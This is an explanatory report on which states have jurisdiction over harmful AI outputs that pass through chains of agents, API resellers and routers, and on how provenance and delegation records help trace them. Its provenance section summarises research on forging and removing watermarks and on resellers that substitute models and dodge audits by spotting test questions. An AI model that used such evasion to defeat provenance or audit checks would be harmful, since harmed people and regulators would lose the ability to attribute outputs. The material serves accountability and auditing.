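# Jurisdiction over AI outputs that pass through chains of agents and APIs

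## The three questions of jurisdiction and an example chain

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, decide cases and compel obedience. It becomes hard to tell which states have jurisdiction when an AI output, such as a report or a score, harms somebody in one country after companies in several others have produced it, altered it and passed it on. The injured person has to find out who did what, whose law covers it and which court will hear the claim, and the answers can involve different countries.

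A *chain* is the sequence of models, agents and services that an AI output passes through before it affects someone. A *hop* is one move from one service or agent to the next. Most hops use an *API*, an interface through which one program sends requests to another and receives its answers. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions through other software, with few or no human approvals between steps. Its *principal* is the person or company it acts for.

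### What each company in a chain can see

In the simplest arrangement, a company's agent sends its request directly to the company that runs the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange as a loop. The agent tells the model which tools it may use, the model returns a *tool call* (an instruction to search a database, say), and the agent carries out the call and sends back the result. One finished report may therefore take dozens of exchanges. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company behind the agent and the company behind the model may be different legal entities. It lists recruitment among the common uses, with agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails.

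Many agents reach the model through an intermediary instead. The industry uses the words router, relay and gateway more or less interchangeably, and an intermediary that sells access is a reseller. Customers use intermediaries for lower prices, easier payment or models unavailable in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives the same reasons for the spread of unofficial resellers. OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month (tokens are the word fragments by which model companies bill) and 10 million users, according to figures cited in *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

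Most of the difficulty in tracing a request later comes from how the router handles it. According to Xie and colleagues, the router first checks the customer's credential, which the router itself issued. It then picks one of its own accounts with a model company, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage. The router ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a new one to the model company, so it holds the prompt, the answer and every tool input and output in readable form.

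The model company reads the text of the request but may see only that it came from the router's account. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, and by default none tied each customer to its own credential at the model company. Customers, in turn, cannot observe how the gateway routes a request or which model it selects, as *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes.

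To measure what customers get, Wu and colleagues sent the same questions to 20 relays and to the official APIs. In the first round, the answers of seven of the ten cheap relays differed detectably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These differences don't show which model ran, because changed settings or stored answers can also cause them. The researchers also screened 3,332 responses for harmful insertions and confirmed none, although four relays returned tool calls that the request had expressly forbidden. Their most difficult observation for jurisdiction is that when several intermediaries handle a request, the answer may show that something went wrong without showing at which intermediary.

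On its other side, the agent deals with tools and other agents. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the application that hosts the agent keeps the full conversation. Each tool server receives only the context it needs and cannot inspect the other servers. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers one agent handing a whole task to another. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the agent handing over the task has access to a description of the other agent and to the task's number, progress and result, but not to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

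A service in a chain can do three things with an output, and the law often treats them differently:

- **Relaying** passes the output on with its meaning intact. Converting an answer from one API's format to another's still counts as relaying.
- **Transforming** changes what the output conveys, by translating it, summarising it or turning it into a score.
- **Acting** uses the output to change something outside the chain's own data: a payment goes out, an email leaves, an application fails.

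The label depends on what the service did in that instance. A router that advertises itself as a mere conduit but replaces the model's answer with another has transformed the output. The labels also do not determine anyone's legal role, such as provider or controller, because statutes define those roles by their own tests.

### Prescribing, adjudicating and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different rules govern each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the standard American definitions. They come from the Restatement (Fourth) of foreign relations law, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2018. Jurisdiction to *prescribe* is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to *adjudicate* is its authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through its courts.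 Jurisdiction to *enforce* is its authority to compel compliance, for instance by seizing assets.

Enforcement has the firmest limit, which goes back to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a Frenchman over a collision on the high seas that had killed Turkish nationals. Kamminga (2020) explains in *Extraterritoriality* that the judgment bars a state from exercising its power in any form on another state's territory unless a specific rule permits it. Without such a rule, a French bailiff cannot enforce a French judgment at an office in Singapore, even if the judgment is valid.

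Authorities disagree about the limits on the other two powers, prescribing and adjudicating. Under the *Lotus* judgment, states have a wide measure of discretion. Kamminga thinks this overstates their freedom, and that a state needs a sufficient connection with events before it legislates for them or tries them. According to the Restatement, prescribing requires a "genuine connection", but customary international law puts no such limit on adjudicating. Ryngaert doubts the latter point. A 2025 GPSolo article for American practitioners argues that countries have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on the laws they make. The dispute matters less than it seems to for a company in a chain, because legislatures do write laws that reach abroad, and the company's practical protection comes from the limits on enforcement and the mostly domestic or EU rules on which defendants a court may summon.

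Applicable law and liability resemble jurisdiction but are separate questions. *Applicable law* is the country's law that a court uses to decide a private dispute, which may be foreign law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) illustrates the difference between jurisdiction and applicable law with two EU regulations. Brussels I Recast covers which court may hear a case, and Rome I covers which country's law governs a contract. *Liability* is whether a particular defendant must answer for a particular harm under the applicable law. A court can have jurisdiction, apply foreign law and find the defendant not liable.

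A small example, based on the California rules that GPSolo describes, shows how these three questions differ. Suppose a software firm outside the United States runs a website that collects names and email addresses but has no posted privacy policy. Californians can use the site, though the firm does nothing to attract them.

- *Prescribe:* California's online privacy statute requires a policy from any operator that collects such data from California residents, wherever the operator sits. California's law therefore covers the firm.
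- *Adjudicate:* California's courts have power over the firm only if it deliberately directed its business at Californians. A passive website is not enough, so they probably cannot hear the case.
- *Enforce:* California cannot send officers to the firm's home country, and the firm has nothing in California to seize.
- *Applicable law:* a user who sues in the firm's home country will find a court with jurisdiction, but that court chooses the governing law by its own rules and may not choose California's.
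- *Liability:* even if it does, the user must still show that a missing privacy policy entitles her to money.

Good technical records do not settle the last question either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action or whether whoever gave the permission had the authority to do so. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". It also promotes a registration scheme that its authors designed, but one can accept the observation without accepting the scheme.

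### Territory, effects, nationality and targeting

A state that claims jurisdiction needs a connection to the matter. The oldest such connection is territory. International law recognises a state's power to make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory, according to the Restatement text reprinted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page of an online law casebook. Under the effects rule on the same page, a state may also legislate for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within its territory. The third ground is nationality. H2O's *United States v. Walczak* reprints the corresponding rule, under which a state may regulate what its nationals do abroad. Companies also have a nationality for this purpose, as Kamminga notes.

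States once rarely claimed jurisdiction over events abroad. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes the growth of such claims partly to the movement of people across borders and the rise of multinational companies. In commercial cases, states have often based jurisdiction on the effects of foreign conduct within their territory. An American court stated this doctrine in a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, and the EU now relies on it in competition cases against American technology companies. Yet states have never agreed on how large or how direct an effect must be, and on the internet almost anything has some effect almost everywhere.

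*Targeting* is a narrower test, which a business meets only if it directed its activity at people in a particular country. Merely being accessible there is not enough. Prices in the local currency or a translated website are typical evidence. The test helps decide whether an American state's courts can summon a defendant from outside the state, and in some countries consumers can sue at home under their home law only if the supplier targeted their country. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, expects AI to give such rules "new twists" without changing the underlying problem. One likely twist is that the company at the far end of a chain may have targeted only the reseller that buys from it.

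Several states can have good grounds for jurisdiction at once, and in a cross-border chain they usually do. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers for conduct that British rules already covered, because American insurers had been affected. No settled rule of international law determines which state's claim prevails. Ryngaert finds too little state practice to support a customary duty to weigh other states' interests, though he argues that general principles such as proportionality may require something close to it.

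A server's location is usually among the weakest territorial ties, though it looks like the most solid, partly because it can change from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Data residency*, in the Claude documentation, states that by default the model may process an API request in any available geography, while a separate setting governs where data are stored. Microsoft's "Global" deployments may process a request in any region of its Azure cloud, though stored data stay in the geography the customer chose. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a global option that can send a request to any of its commercial regions. Connected services can add other locations, and Anthropic warns customers who choose US-only processing that a service such as Slack may still handle data outside the country. Two identical requests sent a minute apart could run on different continents without the sender or the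 person affected knowing.

A server's location is also weak evidence of who made the decisions or who was harmed by them. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool on cloud servers in the United States and Singapore with staff in India and Nigeria, and remarks that only a lawyer would try to name a single place where the training happens. Ryngaert asks whether a banking transaction has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank account, a territorial link he suggests may be too thin. An AI output that passes through a country's data centre has much the same kind of link to that country.

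A server's location can still matter. A statute can make the place of transmission decisive, as California's wiretap law does for communications sent from, received in, or passing through the state. And a state can always act against a machine in its territory.

### The example: a false fraud conviction

In this invented example, an Indian firm sells background checks on job applicants, which an AI agent carries out. The agent calls a Californian company's model through a reseller in Singapore. The reseller forwards the request to California and returns the answer, which the agent adopts as its report on an applicant who lives in Brussels. A second agent of the Indian firm translates the report into French and reduces it to a score. The score and the French report go to a recruitment agency in London. The agency's own agent flags the application because of the score and sends the French report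 to an employer in Lyon, which rejects the applicant.

The report falsely states that she was convicted of fraud. She claims €60,000 for her losses, of which €40,000 arose in Belgium and €20,000 in France.

The table follows the output from the model to the employer and labels each hop by what the receiving side does with it.

| Hop | From | To | What the receiver does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
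| 1 | Model company, California | Reseller, Singapore | Returns the answer to its customer | Relay |
| 2 | Reseller, Singapore | Background-check agent, India | Adopts the answer as its report and hands it over | Relay |
| 3 | Background-check agent, India | Second agent of the same firm, India | Translates the report and produces a score | Transform |
| 4 | Second agent, India | Recruitment agency's agent, London | Flags the application and sends the report to Lyon | Act (and relay of the report) |
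| 5 | Recruitment agency's agent, London | Employer, Lyon | Rejects the applicant | Act |

The example leaves open where the servers were and where the false conviction came from, as a real dispute would at the start. The model may have invented the conviction, the agent's request may have contained it, or the reseller may have altered the answer on the way, in which case the first label in the table is wrong.

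Each company also starts out knowing only part of the chain. The Californian company has a request made under the reseller's account, which need not mention the Indian firm. The reseller could read the English text but never saw the translation, the score or the rejection. If the London agency's agent dealt with the Indian firm over A2A, it received a report and a score with no indication of which model was used. The applicant has only the rejection from Lyon.

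## Tracing an output back to the model that produced it

To work out which law covers an AI output, an investigator first needs to know which model produced it, which company ran that model, and when and where. A *provenance record* is data showing where an output came from and how it changed along the way. Signed metadata and watermarks travel with the output. The company that ran the model may also keep logs, and an investigator can test a service from outside to see which model it appears to use.

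### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It works like a sealed label on a file:

1. The software that creates the file writes statements about it, for example that an AI system generated it, which system, and when.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
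3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate ties the key to an organisation, and an independent service can add a signed time.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. Editing software can add a new signed record that points back to the old one.

A valid signature proves that the certificate's holder made these statements about this file and that nobody has altered the file since. The statements may still be false, because a reseller could sign an image with its own certificate and name the wrong model. The certificate may give the organisation's home country, but the metadata doesn't have to record where the server was.

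Metadata are also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy them from the original file, and many platforms discard them when they convert an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata attached, to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. A plain-text answer sent through an API usually has no file to hold a signature in the first place. Some schemes hide the data in invisible characters, but the next program that handles the text may remove them.

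### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can reconstruct the division at every position and count the green tokens.

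The detector then asks how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. An ordinary text of that length would contain about 100 green tokens. If the text contains 140, z is 5.7, a score that roughly one in a hundred million ordinary texts would reach.

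The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of editing. Suppose a paraphrase leaves half of the original pattern intact and the rest falls green or red by chance. The expected count drops from 140 to 120 and z to 2.8, a value that unmarked text reaches about once in 400 tries. That is weak evidence for an accusation, especially if somebody has checked hundreds of documents. A longer text makes up for the loss, and at 800 tokens z would be 5.7 again after the same paraphrase. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people heavily rewrite watermarked text and needed 800 tokens on average to detect the mark at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

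Translation is worse because it replaces every token, so the green count falls back to chance. Some newer watermarks are designed to survive translation by depending on the meaning of the text. Mohamed and Gubri (2025) tested such methods and found that they still failed for languages with less training data, though translating the text back before running the detector recovered much of the signal. Summarizing weakens a watermark in two ways, by replacing words and by shortening the text.

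A detected watermark indicates that a model using a particular key produced the words. It normally doesn't show when or where they were produced, or for which customer. A watermark can also be forged. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn to imitate one by querying the model, for less than $50. The model company usually keeps the key, so a claimant may need the cooperation of the company she wants to sue.

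### Watermarks in images

Image watermarks commonly rely on two neural networks that developers train together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to read them. During training, developers crop, compress and resize the marked images so that the second network learns to read the watermark in damaged copies. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or an upload that removes all metadata.

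Image watermarks are vulnerable to deliberate removal. *UnMarker*, an attack by Kassis and Hengartner (2025) that needs no access to the detector, cut the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. An image watermark that survives proves much the same as a text watermark. Some also carry an identifier that links to a fuller database record, which can supply the time and the model version if the database still exists.

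### Logs and fingerprints of outputs

A model company can trace a text by searching for a match among stored copies of its model's answers, or among *fingerprints*, which are shorter codes computed from each answer's content. An exact hash, one kind of fingerprint, fails to match if even one character of the text has changed. A fingerprint based on meaning can still match after more editing, but is also more likely to match an independently written text on the same subject.

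Krishna, Song and colleagues tested a search that tolerates rewording in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023). They stored 15 million model outputs, had another model paraphrase some of them, and then searched the store for matches. The search identified 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

A log can establish more than any mark. It may record the model version, the exact time, the full request and the processing region, and it is often the only evidence of that region. If the request came through a reseller, however, the log will usually list the reseller as the customer. The company also controls the log and may delete it on a schedule, or may never have kept the text because a customer paid for it not to.

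### Testing a service from outside

Logs show what the model company returned, but a reseller may have sent the request to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes two ways of recognising a model by its behaviour. Active methods plant a distinctive behaviour in the model or send prompts designed to elicit telltale answers, while passive methods look for patterns in ordinary text.

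*Real Money, Fake Models* used an active method called LLMmap, which sends crafted prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a service answers) and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. The study found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints belonging to three of them. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this identity check. For instance, the models that two resellers offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

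To measure the method's errors, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. If those rates carry over to real resellers, the method would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 endpoints on average, so error cannot explain eleven failures. A single match is still only probable evidence, and the researchers add that it doesn't establish what the seller intended.

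A correct match can mislead too. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A model company could accept that its model produced a harmful answer and still argue that the reseller's settings caused the error.

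Resellers can also replace the model for only some requests, which is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each returned answer is under it. Because honest services use different settings, the auditor then adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the batch looks typical overall. The auditor counts the answers that remain very improbable and compares that count with what the settings used by honest services produce.

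The company tried this with six substitute models and 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute supplied one answer in ten, *API-TAIL* detected it within 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every honest endpoint. Two older tests, which the company adapted and calibrated on the same honest settings, detected nothing in the short-answer trials. But in one set-up, *API-TAIL* never detected the previous release of the same model when it supplied one answer in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The method also requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

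According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), dishonest sellers can evade detection by recognising test questions and answering those with the real model, or by mixing real and substitute answers. The paper also notes that some substitutions may be innocent, because a busy service may send requests to a less loaded variant.

The greatest limitation for a legal claim is that all these tests examine a service only at the time of the test, so they cannot establish which model wrote a particular answer months earlier. The service may also have shut down before anyone can test it. Of the 17 resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, four had shut down by the time of writing, and 15 were run by individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity.

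| Evidence | Model | Company | Time | Place of processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | If the signer names it | The signer | Yes, with an independent time stamp | No |
| Watermark | Any model using the key | The key's owner | Usually not | No |
| Company log | Yes | Yes, and the account that sent the request | Yes | If the company recorded it |
| Behavioural test | A probable match | Not by itself | Only the period of the test | No |

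### How often a mark survives a chain

Losses add up quickly. Suppose a marked output makes four hops, and each hop independently keeps the mark with probability 0.8. The chance that the mark survives all four hops is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

A missing mark is only weak evidence that an output came from somewhere else, because no mark is found in the other 59% of the marked model's outputs. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an output is equally likely to have come from the marked model or from a source that never marks anything. Finding no mark should lower the probability of the marked model only from 50% to 37% (0.59 × 0.5, divided by 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.5).

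Some hops are more likely than others to remove a watermark. A format conversion may keep nearly every text watermark, while a translation may keep almost none. If any hop always destroys the watermark, the chance that it survives the whole chain is zero. An investigator therefore learns more from finding the most destructive hop than from counting hops.

### What the law requires companies to mark

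Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply.

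A voluntary EU Code of Practice of June 2026 explains how to mark AI-generated content. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that, under the Code, signatories should use at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique is good enough at present. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* lists signed metadata and an invisible watermark as the two main techniques, with fingerprinting or logging as an optional extra. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, considers it the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for metadata.

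The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set out what providers need not mark. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators will probably start from them. For a chain of agents, these are the important passages:

- Point 63 excludes an agent's intermediate reasoning, and also actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as a web request.
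- Point 68 excludes source code, short sequences of numbers or letters, and messages that one machine sends to another for automatic processing, including messages between agents. The machine-to-machine exclusion lasts only as long as no person perceives the message.
- Point 73 confirms that providers need not keep a full provenance chain recording the content's origin and later changes.

The European Commission reasons that the duty exists to help people distinguish artificial content and avoid deception, and that a message can't deceive anyone if no one reads it. It also allows providers to weigh the cost of marking against the benefit. Another argument is practical: a watermark that changes a character in a program or web request could stop it from working.

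These are good reasons in a law about deception, but the exemptions make attribution harder because the exempt messages are often the ones that carry an output from one company to the next. If the last system in the chain produces text for people to read, its provider must mark that text, but the mark need only show that AI was involved. Under point 94, providers also should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose. Everyone in a chain could comply fully, and the person harmed would still have no record of the companies upstream.

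California requires more information about fewer kinds of content. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the state's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers images, video and audio but not text. An amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

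Under the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters (2026) published, the hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping don't count as alterations. An investigator would get most of the information they first need about a marked image from these details.

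SB 1000 also changed the rules for companies that license their systems to others, which is how many chains begin. The provider must tell the licensee about its duties. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, or the licensee did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. However, the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, so it may never learn of a modification that would require it to act.

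According to the text of another statute, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), from 1 January 2027 large online platforms must detect provenance data that follow a recognised standard and must not knowingly remove them where technically feasible. Government lawyers enforce the Act, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Morgan Lewis notes that private individuals cannot sue under it.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio and video. They require a visible label in many cases, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and inform their users. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request, but must then keep logs about that user for at least six months. Those logs could help an investigator more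 than the visible label would have.

| Law | Content | What the hidden mark must convey | Duties further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Text, images, audio and video for people | That AI generated or altered the content | Platforms are encouraged to preserve marks |
| California | Images, audio and video | Provider, system, version, time, identifier, and whether created or altered | Licensees must keep systems compliant; large platforms must not knowingly remove marks from 2027 |
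| China | Text, images, audio and video | That the content is synthetic, provider's name or code, content number | Platforms must check for marks and inform users |

### Tracing the false conviction

Suppose the rejected applicant in Brussels has obtained the French report and the score. The score is less useful, because a single number cannot carry a watermark. Point 68 of the EU guidelines excludes short sequences of numbers in any case, and California's Act does not cover text.

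Whether the EU rules required a mark on the French report is less clear, even assuming that the AI Act reaches the Indian firm. The firm could argue that point 68 exempts the English report because the first agent passed it to another machine, and that the second agent only translated it, which the guidelines list among the minor changes that need no mark. A regulator could answer that the two agents form one system whose final product is a generated report for people to read. The guidelines do not address this combination, but the regulator's reading fits their purpose better, since otherwise a firm could avoid the duty by splitting the work between two agents.

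A watermark test on the French text could mislead her. Translation will have destroyed any watermark from the English report, but the model that translated it may have added its own. If another company supplied that model, a positive result would lead her to a company that only translated the allegation. If the same Californian company supplied both models, she would identify the right company, but the result wouldn't prove who wrote the English text. Translating the report back into English might recover part of the original watermark signal, but a report on one applicant is probably too short for a firm conclusion.

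She needs the English report, the request that produced it, and the logs at each company. The Indian firm should have the report, the Singapore reseller could read it as it passed, and the Californian company may have logged its answer. Comparing the copies can show where the conviction first appeared:

- *In the request that reached California:* the false statement entered before the model ran, perhaps from a search result that the agent had collected.
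- *In the model's logged answer but not in the request:* the model invented it.
- *In the Indian firm's copy but not in the model's logged answer:* somebody changed the text after it left California, and the reseller's records are needed to tell whether the reseller or the Indian firm did it.
- *Nowhere in California, because there is no matching record:* the log may have expired, or the reseller may have used another model.

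In the last case, a behavioural test of the reseller is worth running. A failure would support the suspicion that it substitutes models, but would not prove which model wrote her report. She should therefore first ask all three companies to preserve their records, before they delete the logs that could settle the question.

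## Tracing an action back to the person who authorised it

An investigator who knows which model wrote the false report still needs a *delegation record* to find out who ordered it, or who allowed an agent to pass it on. This is data showing who authorised an agent, to do what, and through which intermediaries. In the example, the London agency's agent ordered the background check from the Indian firm's agent. A good record would let the Indian firm confirm that the agent placing the order belonged to the agency and that someone there had permitted it to order checks. Whether that permission also legally binds the agency is a separate question.

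### A delegation token, step by step

Software commonly proves its permission with an *access token*, a small piece of data, usually signed, that a service checks before it carries out a request. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for giving one program limited access to another, an authorisation server issues these tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension that lets an agent obtain a token naming both itself and the person it acts for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the extension in 2020 as RFC 8693. At the London agency it could work like this:

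1. A recruiter logs in, and the agency's authorisation server issues a token that identifies her. This is the *subject token*, because the agent will act on her behalf.
2. The agent has a token of its own, the *actor token*.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, with the name of the service it wants to call and the permission it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens against the agency's policy. A field in the subject token called `may_act` can name an agent that is allowed to act for the recruiter.
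5. The server issues a new token for that one service, valid for a short time.
6. The agent presents the new token to the Indian firm's agent, which checks who issued it, whom it is meant for and whether it has expired.

The new token, much simplified, might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.london-agency.example",
  "aud": "https://checks.indian-firm.example",
  "sub": "recruiter@london-agency.example",
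  "act": { "sub": "screening-agent@london-agency.example" },
  "scope": "order_background_check",
  "exp": 1789466400
}
```

The first two fields name the issuer and the intended recipient. The recruiter is the subject (`sub`), the agent is the actor (`act`), and `scope` is the permission. The last field is the expiry time in machine-readable form, here 10:00 UTC on 15 September 2026.

The token is useful as evidence because it names the agent separately from the recruiter, which RFC 8693 calls delegation. With impersonation, the token names only the recruiter, so the Indian firm cannot distinguish her from her agent. An agent that supplies no actor token can obtain only an impersonation token. Even if the agent supplies an actor token, the authorisation server may leave out the agent's name.

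The `act` field can also record earlier actors. Suppose the Indian firm's first agent exchanges the token for one it can use with the second agent. The new token can name the first Indian agent as the current actor, with the London agent nested inside as an earlier one. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. A mistake in this history therefore causes no error at the time and may go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

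*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things missing from `act`: the limits set at each hop, proof that the delegating agent agreed, and a way to pause and ask the user. Suppose the recruiter wanted only an employment history, but an agent further along the chain asked for a criminal-record check. The last token would include the wider permission but not the hop where it was added.

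A draft by engineers from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. In the sample entry, one agent permits another only to check the inventory of item 123. The authorisation server signs the entry. The delegating agent can sign it too, so that neither can invent or deny it alone, but this second signature is optional. The draft is a proposal, not an IETF standard. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* for agents, also a draft, covers consent at the start of the chain by asking the user to approve a specific agent.

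Companies may not want to reveal the whole chain. The Indian firm, for instance, might not want its customers to know that it buys from a reseller. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions of the record. Some disclose every actor, while others disclose only a subset or the current one. A claimant would want full disclosure, but the companies choose the version before there is a claimant.

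### Signed requests, identifiers and registries

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, so the token alone is weak evidence of who sent a request. A signed request is stronger evidence. Under HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 IETF standard, the sender signs selected parts of the request, such as the address and a hash of the body, and the recipient checks the signature with the sender's public key. The check fails if any of those parts were changed after signing.

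*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes adding a signed record tied to the exact bytes the agent sent after it received permission. With such a record, the London agency could not easily dispute what its agent had ordered.

A signature proves that someone with the key sent the request, but a claimant needs to know who that was. Agents can carry identifiers, and a common format is the SPIFFE ID, which looks like a web address. According to an early draft for the IETF (2026), a SPIFFE ID is unique only within a *trust domain*, roughly the systems that one organisation administers. The London agency can give its agent the identifier `spiffe://london-agency.example/screening-agent`, but the Indian firm still has to find out which company runs that domain.

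Reece (2026) explains in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that software can automatically fetch an unknown company's public key but cannot establish by itself that the key belongs to the company named. Somebody first has to tie the key to a real organisation, for example by checking a company register. Later keys can then inherit the link.

A registry of agents could do that check once for everybody. Blycha and colleagues propose one that would tie each agent to one or more identified legal persons. A2A, the standard for handing tasks between agents, relies on the more modest Agent Card, a public file in which the operator describes its agent and names itself. The operator can sign the card, but no independent body has to confirm the name.

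### Joining the logs of several companies

Because each company in a chain logs only its own part, an investigator has to fit the parts together.

A *trace identifier* makes that easier. Under Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the first service creates a random 32-character code and sends it with its request. Each later service passes the code on and adds a shorter code for its own step. If all the companies in the example had kept the same trace identifier, an investigator could search each log for it and put the entries in order.

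Trace identifiers, which engineers designed for finding faults, are weak evidence. Nobody signs them, and any company can drop an identifier or start a new one when a request enters its systems. Matching hashes are stronger evidence. If the reseller logged a hash of the report it sent and the Indian firm logged the same hash on arrival, the text did not change between them.

Even joined logs may not record who authorised an action. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) observes that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently recording delegation or what the user intended. A log could show that an agent sent a report at 10:02 but not who had allowed it to.

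### What the protocols and standards bodies have settled

The two main agent protocols do little themselves to trace an action back to the person who authorised it. MCP, which connects agents to tools, has optional authorisation rules based on OAuth. Since June 2025, these rules have forbidden tool servers from forwarding the tokens they receive to other services. This improves security, but a server then needs a new token to call the next service, and the record of who authorised the action is kept only if the new token includes it. A2A uses ordinary web login methods and keeps the user's identity out of its messages.

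The IETF has made more progress on identifying agents than on tracing them across companies. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. By September 2026 the IETF's group on identity for software had adopted the draft, making it an official work item but not yet a standard. Reece's August 2026 draft only sets out requirements. It concludes that no widely deployed mechanism both lets a company independently verify another organisation's chain of delegation and supports cancelled permissions and joined audit records.

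There is less agreement on how agents should communicate. At an IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants strongly supported a working group on agent protocols but opposed its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026). The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe such shows of hands as non-binding. Forkast reported that the IETF also declined at that meeting to set up a group on how agents find one another.

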